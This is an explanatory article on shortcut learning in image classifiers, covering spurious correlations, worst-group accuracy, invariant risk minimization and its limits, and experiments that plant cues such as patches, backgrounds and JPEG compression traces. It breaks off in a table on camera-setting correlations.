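# Do the associations vision models learn survive a change of environment? Tests for shortcut learning

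## What a shortcut is, and why ordinary test scores miss it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a photograph. Most are now neural networks, which developers train by adjusting the network's internal parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of photographs. No one specifies what distinguishes a cow, so the network comes to depend on whatever in the pictures correlates with the label, which may be the animal itself, the grass under it, the texture of its hide or the camera settings.

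A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. For example, a classifier that labels any animal on grass "cow" does well on farm photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. The animal is the core feature, the part of the image that determines the label. Grass has a spurious correlation with "cow", a link between a cue and the label that holds only in some settings.

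### How training settles on a cue

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, treated it as one of two general principles for estimating a function from examples. Take n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, a classifier f, and a loss ℓ, which is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. ERM looks for the parameters of f that minimize the average loss:

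(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This formula does not include which part of the image produced the answer. Any cue that lowers the average is acceptable, and a cue that lowers it further is better.

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. A background rule answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. A shape rule uses the animal's outline and gets 92% of the photographs right on either background. It misses the rest because some animals are far away or half hidden.

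| Group | Images | Background rule, correct | Shape rule, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

If the loss counts errors, ERM selects the rule whose cue is less noisy in the training data. Here that is the background rule, which makes 50 errors to the shape rule's 80. A model with access to both cues would still do best to follow the background when they disagree, because the background is right on 76 of those 122 photographs and the outline on 46. If the shape rule were 96% accurate, it would make only 40 errors, and ERM would select it instead.

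Each of the first four rows of the table is a group: all images that share both a label and a cue value. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the background rule and 92% for the shape rule. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used the measure on real networks. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land, an ERM model trained with early stopping scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. The worst group is usually the smallest group in the training data, but it can differ from one model to the next. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) therefore also reports minority-group accuracy, which is always measured on the smallest group.

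Real classifiers mix many cues instead of choosing one, but a linear model shows why mixing does not remove the problem. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a model adds a core feature with weight u, a spurious feature with weight v, and a noise term, and the sign of the total gives the label. Each feature equals +1 or −1 on average. Ignoring the noise, for images with the label +1, the average score is u + v in the common images, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and u − v in the rare images, where it disagrees. Increasing v therefore raises the score of the common images and lowers the score of the rare ones, and once v exceeds u, the typical rare image is misclassified. These errors barely lower the average accuracy over all images because there are so few rare images.

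An ordinary test set does not expose the shortcut either. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data for testing. If they hold back 200 of the 1,000 photographs, about 190 will show an animal on its usual background, and the background rule will score about 95% against 92% for the shape rule. The shortcut therefore ranks first, and a larger random sample would only make that ranking more certain. Even a developer who looked for cows on sand would find only about five in the test set.

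### Where the idea comes from

This worry is older than modern neural networks. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image datasets a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. A classifier given only cropped cars from five datasets still identified the dataset correctly 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Their inspection of the images suggested that this was because the datasets favoured different kinds of pictures, such as cars seen from the side in one and racing cars in another.

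Torralba and Efros then trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. Average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them, was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. The classifiers were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, so deep networks did not create the problem. The drop alone doesn't show that the classifiers learned shortcuts, because test sets also differ in difficulty. A "person" classifier they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets and 20.7 on ImageNet itself. Labellers also disagree about which objects belong in a category, which lowers scores across datasets whatever cue a classifier uses.

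Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered such failures from vision, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argued that they were one phenomenon. They demonstrated it with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules solve the training task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and no test with the original layout can distinguish between them.

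The stars and moons are in one way a harder case than the cows and camels, because position predicted the label in every training image, leaving no group of exceptions to score separately. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used position in this way, so a model's design also limits which shortcuts it can learn.

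Other communities have their own names for the failure, and the names overlap without being synonyms:

- *Clever Hans effect.* Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic and in fact responded to his trainer's posture. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, use him as the model for a classifier that gives right answers from an unintended cue.
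- *Simplicity bias.* This is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first, sometimes to the exclusion of more reliable ones. It is a cause of shortcuts, and a network can have it without doing any harm.
- *Confounding.* This comes from statistics and the study of causes. A third factor produces a link between two things that do not affect each other.
- *Group robustness.* This is the aim of performing equally well on every group, and work on fairness shares it.

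Psychologists who study animals use the term "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell maze walls apart by colour, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

### Environments, and two ways in which they change

An environment is a setting where someone collects images, such as one hospital, one camera location or one source website. In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same environments as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from different ones. The random split above was an ID test. An OOD test could use a second region where half the cows and half the camels stand on the other animal's usual ground. The background rule would score 50% there, and 5% in a third region where only 5% of the animals stand on their usual ground. The shape rule would still score 92% in both regions, provided that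 outlines looked the same there.

Those two regions contain grass and sand, as the training data did, and only the link to the label has changed. That is correlation shift. Diversity shift is the arrival of kinds of image that were absent from training, such as cows and camels in snow. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, gave both shifts a formula. Let p be the distribution of images in the training environment and q the distribution in the test environment, and let z run over the features that do not determine the label, such as backgrounds. For features that occur in only one of the two environments,

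diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

and for features that occur in both,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

where the sum runs over the labels y. The correlation formula measures how far the probability of each label, given the feature, moves between environments. The square root gives little weight to features that hardly occur in one of them. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. If background is the only feature that counts, the evenly mixed region has a correlation shift of 0.45 from the training data, the reversed region has 0.90, and neither has any diversity shift. A test set entirely in snow has a diversity shift of 1 and no correlation shift.

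Nobody has a list of the features in real photographs, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell the two environments apart and estimated the shifts from its features, which means their numbers depend on what that network learned. Most of the datasets they measured showed mainly one kind of shift. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green, and the colour matches the label in training but reverses at test time. It shows almost pure correlation shift, while Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, shows mainly diversity shift. The distinction matters in practice because most of the special training methods they compared beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds. Diversity shift can also cause a bad OOD score without any shortcut. For example, a model that identifies animals correctly by day may fail on infrared photographs taken at night because its training data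 contained none.

Many of the models researchers now test this way belong to CLIP, a family trained to match web images with their captions. A user can turn a CLIP model into a classifier without further training by writing a caption for each class and choosing the caption that best matches the image.

### A correlation is not brittle by nature

The background rule is more accurate than the other rule on the 1,000 photographs, and it remains so anywhere that more than 92% of the animals stand on their usual ground. Using it does no harm to a farmer who wants to count cows in one green valley. *Spawrious* (2023) concedes that people use context too, and considers it harmful when a background alone triggers a label for an object that isn't in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a green hillside without animals, which a network may label as a herd of grazing sheep.

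A correlation can be dependable without being causal. In statistics, any non-causal correlation is spurious, but *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example of one that is still useful. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do fairly well, even though changing the tide would not change the light.

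The source of a correlation gives some hint of whether it will hold in a new environment. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those introduced by how a dataset was sampled, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. A new collection of photographs will probably still show waterbirds on water but probably lack the signature. They also point out that which features are relevant depends on the task. If the aim were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the distraction.

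Researchers have not agreed on how to define a shortcut. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found that 126 objected to a correlation because it does not generalize, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it is harmful and 53 because a human would not use it, with some papers in several categories. Only 12 relied on causation. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, propose a formal definition based on pairs of images. A feature is core if two images share its value exactly when they share a label. To measure reliance on background, they would take pairs with the same animal on different backgrounds and pairs with different animals on the same background, and check how far the model's answers follow the background when the labels do not. A rule that uses only the background gets the maximum score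 of 1, and a rule that always identifies the animal gets 0.

This definition is precise but broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists and a model is right on some images and wrong on others, some feature counts as a shortcut relative to the core one. A model that fails only on blurred photographs would therefore have a shortcut, even though changing the background would not hurt its performance.

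A definition that refers to changed conditions avoids this problem but creates another. Bell and Wang point out that researchers who require a correlation to generalize seldom say to which environments. No correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so without a limit on the environments, every correlation would be spurious. Whether the grass cue fails may depend on whether the new photographs come from the next town or from another continent, so researchers have to choose which environments count.

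## What theory says can be learned from several environments

A developer cannot tell from the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels alone whether the background or the outline will still identify the animal in other regions. The link between ground and animal may be the same everywhere while outlines vary because other regions keep different breeds, or outlines may be the same everywhere while the ground varies. Either case could produce exactly these photographs, so a procedure that uses nothing else must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one.

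Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that developers often destroy useful evidence by shuffling together data from different sources. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard benchmark, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers mixed them so that the training and test data would look alike.

Now suppose the developer obtains 1,000 photographs from a second region, where 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground.

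| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an animal on grass is a cow | 95% | 90% |
| Chance that an animal with a cow's outline is a cow | 92% | 92% |

The background's association with the label is now known to be unstable. The shape's association has held in only one comparison, and a third region could show that it varies too. The developer must also keep the photographs from each region separate. On all 2,000 photographs together, the background rule is right 92.5% of the time and the shape rule 92%, so ERM would still select the background rule.

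### The invariance principle

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical procedure. It relies on the idea that a target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with the target itself. For every environment e,

Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ)

Yᵉ is the target in environment e, S is the set of measured variables that directly cause it, and X_Sᵉ is the values of those variables in e. The function g is the same in every environment. The noise εᵉ covers all other influences on the target, has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the causes. The measured variables may change in any way between environments.

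The procedure goes through every subset of the measured variables and tests whether the target, given that subset, behaves the same way in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets share. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable it returns is a direct cause. In one example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset failed. Once the analysis accounted for the gene YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant.

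With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the procedure returns no variables. Adding environments can enlarge the set of causes that the data identify and never shrinks it, though some additions don't help, such as a change to a variable unrelated to all the others. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, two environments are enough to identify the causes when the change between the environments randomly disturbs every variable except the target.

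This procedure is hard to apply to photographs because it needs a list of meaningful variables. A photograph contains only pixels, which do not cause the animal in it to be a cow. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to learn the stable variables from the data instead of listing them. They introduce the problem with three numbers, where σ² is a variance that differs between environments:

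- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

X₁ is therefore a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Linear regression gives these coefficients for predicting Y:

| Predictors | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments. Using both predictors gives a smaller error in each environment, so ERM puts nearly all the weight on X₂. In an environment where an intervention sets X₂ to one million, ERM's predictions would be wrong by more than 900,000, while the rule Y = X₁ would work as well as before.

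Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for features on which one classifier is the best choice in every training environment at once:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rᵉ(w′∘Φ).

The function Φ turns an image into features, the classifier w turns those features into a label, and w∘Φ applies Φ and then w. Rᵉ is the average loss on images from environment e, and Σₑ adds up the training environments. Without the condition on the second line, this would be ERM. In the two regions above, features that record only the outline satisfy the condition, but features that record only the background violate it, because the best classifier would give an image with grass a 95% probability of showing a cow in one region and 90% in the other.

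The condition is difficult to enforce directly, since checking it means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained with a simpler version called IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ

Here Φ is the whole model, which outputs a score, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the loss in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. It is zero when rescaling the scores would not reduce the loss there, so the squared term penalizes a model whose scores are too confident in one environment and too cautious in another. The number λ sets how much weight this penalty gets relative to accuracy.

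### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

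Given these percentages, the colour rule has an expected accuracy of 85% in training (assuming environments of equal size) and 10% in the test, and the shape rule has an expected accuracy of 75% everywhere. The table compares these figures with the accuracies of the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule or network | Training environments | Test environment |
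|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained with IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network trained with ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ERM network behaves much like the colour rule. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any combination of colour and shape can achieve, so it had presumably also memorized some of the training images. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but 49.8 points higher in the test, where it was 6.1 points below that of the network trained without colour.

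Choosing the model with the best result in its worst training environment would not have helped, because the colour rule scores at least 80% in both environments, while the shape rule scores only 75%. IRM can reject the colour rule because colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

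Other methods that aim for invariance have done less well on this dataset. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) measured invariance by testing how well a simple classifier could identify an image's environment from a network's internal features. On Colored MNIST, most methods achieved invariance across the training environments but not in the test environment. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, invariance made the features less useful in unseen environments.

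### How many environments are enough

Colored MNIST has one unstable cue, whose strength differs between two environments, but real photographs have many. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out what happens as the number of unstable cues grows. In their model, each image mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with d unstable features, whose relation to the label depends on the environment. They assume Gaussian noise in all the features and unlimited images from each of E training environments.

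"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, when inputs are linear mixtures of stable and unstable features, the best invariant rule is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of unstable features, d. If E is at most d and the unstable features are not redundant, some rule satisfies the IRM condition, uses unstable features and has a lower training loss than the rule that uses only stable ones.

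An example with two unstable features, background and lighting, shows how this can happen. Each number below is how strongly a feature points to the correct label on average, and the noise is the same throughout.

| Environment | Background | Lighting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B (training) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C (extra training environment) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
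| D (test) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The strengths of background and lighting each differ between A and B, but their sum is the same in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies the IRM condition on A and B but predicts the wrong label in D. Adding C to the training data removes the problem, because no weighted combination of the two features has the same non-zero strength in A, B and C. A third unstable feature would require a fourth environment.

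Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that if the unstable features are informative enough, a rule that uses only those features can satisfy the IRM condition and make fewer errors in the training environments than the best invariant rule.

The training objective in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) does not need the earlier assumptions of Gaussian noise and two-valued labels, but its guarantee of removing every unstable feature still requires more training environments than unstable features. Nobody can count the unstable features in a collection of photographs, so a developer cannot check whether this condition holds.

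The guarantee disappears when the mixing is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the unstable features on images like those in the training environments and behaves like an ERM model on all others. The two kinds of image hardly overlap when there are many unstable features. With 100 of them and one choice of the boundary, the classifier differs from the best invariant rule on fewer than 4 training images in a million, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it follows the ERM rule on nearly every image, and if the correlations are also reversed strongly enough there, it gets almost every label wrong. This proves that such a classifier exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training would find it.

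### Invariance in training is not invariance everywhere

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear classifier can miss the truly invariant rule even with infinitely many training environments. It also describes a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant rule that does worse in new environments.

A rule can also fail in a new environment because it leaves out some causes of the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) call features domain-invariant if their relation to the label is the same across the observed environments, and domain-general if it is the same across every environment that the same causal process could produce. They prove that features that include only some of the causes can be domain-invariant without being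 domain-general, even if they include no spurious cue. For example, suppose that whether an animal counts as a cow depends on its outline and its head. A classifier that uses only the outline may look stable if heads vary in the same way in every training region, then fail in a region where they vary differently.

These difficulties come from asking for a rule that works in every possible environment. It is easier to ask for good average performance over environments that resemble the training ones. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume that training and test environments are random draws from one larger population. They bound a model's average loss over that population by its training loss plus four terms. Two depend on how flexible the model is, and two on sample size. The last of these is

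3 × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of training environments and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It does not shrink if the developer collects more images from the same places. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and at 90% confidence this term alone is 1.82 for five environments, so the bound says nothing. It is 0.41 for 100 environments and 0.04 for 10,000. The bound is a worst case, and a real model may do much better than it suggests. Even so, for this purpose a million photographs from five hospitals count more like five observations than a million.

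### Why ordinary training picks the unstable cue

On Colored MNIST, ERM learns to follow the colour because the flipped labels limit the shape rule to 75% accuracy, and colour predicts the training labels better than that. Networks can rely on an unstable cue even when the core feature predicts every training label correctly.

One reason networks learn shortcuts is simplicity bias, the preference for simple patterns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. After training, replacing the digits at random reduced accuracy to about chance, while replacing the photographs at random had almost no effect, so the networks had learned only the digits. In other experiments, the preference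 persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive than the complex one, so a developer can't always tell from the accuracy of two rules which one a network will learn.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identifies two mechanisms that make trained linear classifiers rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is enough for the task.

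They call one of them *geometric skew*. With enough parameters, many classifiers fit all the training images, and gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights. Fitting more images generally takes larger weights. A classifier that ignores the background must fit all 1,000 photographs of cows and camels using the animals and the incidental details of individual pictures. The background helps classify 950 of them, so a classifier that uses it needs the other features mainly for the 50 exceptions. The classifier with the smallest weights therefore uses the background. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related point without proving it. In their example, predicting a target from its cause takes coefficients of around one million, while predicting it from its effect takes coefficients of one millionth or less.

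The other mechanism, *statistical skew*, arises because gradient descent is slow to correct an early mistake. The earlier linear model, with weight u on the core feature and v on the spurious one, shows this even without the noise, when both features equal exactly +1 or −1. The core feature always matches the label, and the spurious feature matches it in 95% of the training images. Both weights start at zero, and the loss on an image is e^(−s), where s is the score multiplied by the label. In the idealized case of very small training steps, v rises to ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.47, and stays there. The core weight u grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size), reaching 6.1 at time 1,000 and 13.0 at time 1,000,000.

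This model correctly labels every image like its training images. In an environment where the spurious feature is five times as strong and points to the wrong label, the score is u − 5v. That score is −1.3 at time 1,000, so the model gets every image wrong, but it rises to +5.6 by time 1,000,000, when the model gets them all right. If the spurious feature had matched the label in half of the training images, v would have stayed at zero throughout.

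### Sparse rules and one environment

A preference for simple rules can also protect a model when the environment changes. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of cats and dogs. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the labels otherwise. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. Hardly anyone expects a real network to learn the swapping rule, but *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) points out that standard learning theory does not explain why a network would not learn it.

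Their explanation is sparsity, which means that a rule depends on few features. The cat-or-dog rule uses one feature, and the swapping rule uses two. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, each using at most k of the n available features. Their theorem needs a number of training images of at least

C × (D + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant, D measures how flexible a rule on k features can be (its VC dimension), ε is the error that the developer will accept, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With this many images, every such h that fits all the training labels has an error of at most ε on any test distribution that satisfies one condition. The features that h or f uses must have the same joint distribution in training and test data. All the other features may change arbitrarily, because neither rule depends on them.

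A second version of the theorem requires only that the training and test data overlap. Any combination of the relevant features that makes up at least a fraction ε of the test data must be at least r times as common in the training data as in the test data, where r is between 0 and 1. A smaller r requires more training images.

The condition has to cover the features used by both the learned rule and the true rule. If h is the swapping rule, the pixel counts as a relevant feature, and a test set without red pixels has no overlap with the training data. The same applies to a shortcut. If every cow in training stood on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the background would fit perfectly with a single feature. So would a rule based on shape, if the outline counts as one feature. Sparsity would give no reason to prefer either rule. The theorem would guarantee nothing about cows on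 sand, since that combination never occurred in training.

Aaronson and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds sparse rules. They also take the features as given, although in a neural network the first layer often mixes all the inputs. They address the second limitation with a version of their result for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space instead of a few given features.

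For data that no rule fits perfectly, they bound the test error of the rule with the fewest training errors by (opt + λ)/r + ε. Here opt is the lowest achievable training error, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule can achieve. On Colored MNIST, with the two training environments pooled, opt is 0.15 (the colour rule) and λ is 0.50 (the shape rule). Colour and shape point to different labels in 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so r is 0.325/0.70, or about 0.46. The bound is therefore about 1.4, and since no error rate can exceed 1, it doesn't rule out the colour rule's actual test error of 90%.

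## Experiments that plant a correlation in the training data

To measure how far a real network will follow a cue that agrees with the label 80% or 95% of the time, experimenters add the cue to the training data themselves. Theorems about idealized models don't settle this question. For example, an experimenter could cut cows and camels out of photographs, paste them onto new backgrounds, and make versions of the dataset in which the background matches the animal in 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the images. The experimenter would then train the same kind of network on each version and test it on images where the link between background and animal holds, is absent or is reversed.

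The animals, the network and the training procedure are the same in every run, so if the scores differ by more than random variation, the strength of the link is the cause. Unaltered photographs don't allow this conclusion, because cows on grass may also differ from cows on sand in breed, light and camera. The 50% version is the control, because it contains any flaws the pasting introduced but no link between ground and label. Colored MNIST, in the previous section, is an experiment of this type with one fixed set of strengths.

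### A white patch and three kinds of network

In a very simple version, Suhail and Sethi (2025, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*) put a white patch of 4×4 pixels into every training image of four small datasets, in a position that depended on the class. They then trained convolutional networks, multi-layer perceptrons (in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer) and vision transformers (which divide an image into tiles and learn which tiles to combine).

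All three were nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much worse without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Larger training steps made accuracy drop further. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added cues based on brightness. Convolutional networks trained with small steps were again more resistant, and vision transformers almost entirely ignored the content of the images.

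This ranking may depend on the cue. The patch differed between classes only in its position, which convolutional networks are poorly suited to using. A watermark gave a different result. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, and they added a similar one to all the test images. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while a vision transformer with almost the same accuracy on clean images lost 8.7. Their accuracy on cartons rose by 40 and 34 points respectively, so both had learned the shortcut.

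Suhail and Sethi's patch also matched the class every time, so they tested only one strength of correlation. A weaker correlation might have affected the three kinds of network differently.

### Dogs that change places

*Spawrious* uses more realistic cues. A text-to-image model generated its 152,064 images, which show four breeds of dog in six kinds of landscape. In the *one-to-one* design, each breed has its own usual background, plus a second that all the breeds share. In the *many-to-many* design, a pair of breeds goes with a pair of backgrounds. Each design has two training environments, and the table gives the hardest version of each design.

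| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle | mountain | beach, then snow | desert or mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain | snow | beach, then snow | desert or mountain |
| Labrador | snow | desert | mountain, then desert | beach or snow |
| Corgi | desert | jungle | mountain, then desert | beach or snow |

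In the one-to-one design, each breed's usual background appears in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and the rest show a beach. In the many-to-many design, each breed has a single background within each training environment.

Every training method in the benchmark reached 98–99% on ID test images. On the OOD test images, a ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 71.3% in the hard one-to-one version and 58.7% in the hard many-to-many version. A rule that used only the background would have scored 0% in both, so the networks had learned a good deal about the breeds. The background still influenced their mistakes. In the one-to-one version, they most often mistook dachshunds on snow for Labradors.

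The many-to-many versions were usually harder, but their correlations are also stronger. In the many-to-many training images, the background always identifies the correct pair of breeds, whereas 3% or 13% of the one-to-one images lack the usual background. The rule "beach or snow means bulldog or dachshund" also holds in both many-to-many environments, so a method that looks for stable rules has no basis for rejecting it. With a ResNet-50, IRM averaged 71.9% over all six versions, compared with 70.2% for ERM and 77.5% for the best method.

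### Camera and compression traces

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, planted cues that, unlike patches and landscapes, are largely invisible. These cues are the traces that a camera or file format leaves in the pixels. Information about how an image was taken or processed is called its *metadata*. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, had shown that metadata influences which images a trained network treats as similar. The new experiments test whether this sensitivity comes from correlations between metadata and content in the training data.

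They use three measures, all of which apply to a network's features, the list of numbers it computes for an image:

- *Metadata prediction* is the accuracy of a simple linear classifier that tries to read the metadata from the features. With six compression settings, guessing would be right 17% of the time.
- *Semantic prediction* is the accuracy of labelling a test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar features.
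- *Semantic prediction distraction* is the extent to which metadata interferes with that labelling.

Suppose the test photograph shows a dog. To measure distraction, the experimenters first give all the dogs in the comparison set the same compression as the test photograph and give everything else another compression. They then swap the two, so that the wrong answers share the test photograph's compression. The distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements, and it is zero for a network that ignores compression. For cameras, the network must find a picture of the same subject from a different type of camera. The wrong pictures come either from the same type of camera as the test photograph or from a different type.

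In their main experiment, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes one of 22 JPEG compression settings. The settings combine 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour detail. Each training image got its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 at seven values of p from 0% to 100%.

They measured the resulting association with Cramér's V, a number from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible):

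V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images and k is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. χ² is the sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count over every combination of class and setting, where the expected count is what we would see if class and setting were unrelated. For the 1,000 cows and camels, the four actual counts are 475, 475, 25 and 25, and each expected count is 250, so χ² is 810 and V is 0.9. In the JPEG experiment, V roughly equals p, so it was about 0.1 when p was 10% and 0.8 when p was 80%.

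Metadata prediction for JPEG was close to chance at p = 0 and rose with p, as did distraction. When Stojnić and colleagues compressed the test images by the same scheme as the training set, semantic prediction accuracy rose as the link became stronger. On the original test images, it hardly changed for weak links and fell clearly for strong ones. Testing only on the matched images would therefore have ranked the networks with the strongest shortcut highest.

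Compression alone could not identify an image's class, because even at p = 100% about 45 classes share each JPEG version. Yet when Stojnić and colleagues plotted the features of two classes from the network trained at p = 100%, the images were separated by compression and the classes were almost completely mixed. Measurements of the layers suggest how this happens. All the networks picked up metadata in their early layers. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet lost much of it in the deeper layers, while one trained with a strong link between metadata and class kept it.

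The effect also appeared in vision transformers, and when the planted cue was image size instead of compression. It was stronger when the link between cue and class was complete for some classes and absent for others than when it was partial for all of them. Planting JPEG cues made the networks better at predicting resizing, camera maker and aperture, none of which the experimenters had manipulated.

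A further experiment used photographs with captions from the web. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a large public collection, come with a record of their camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for instance, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then built three training sets of 6.4 million images each:

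| Training set | How they chose the images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings | 0.396 |
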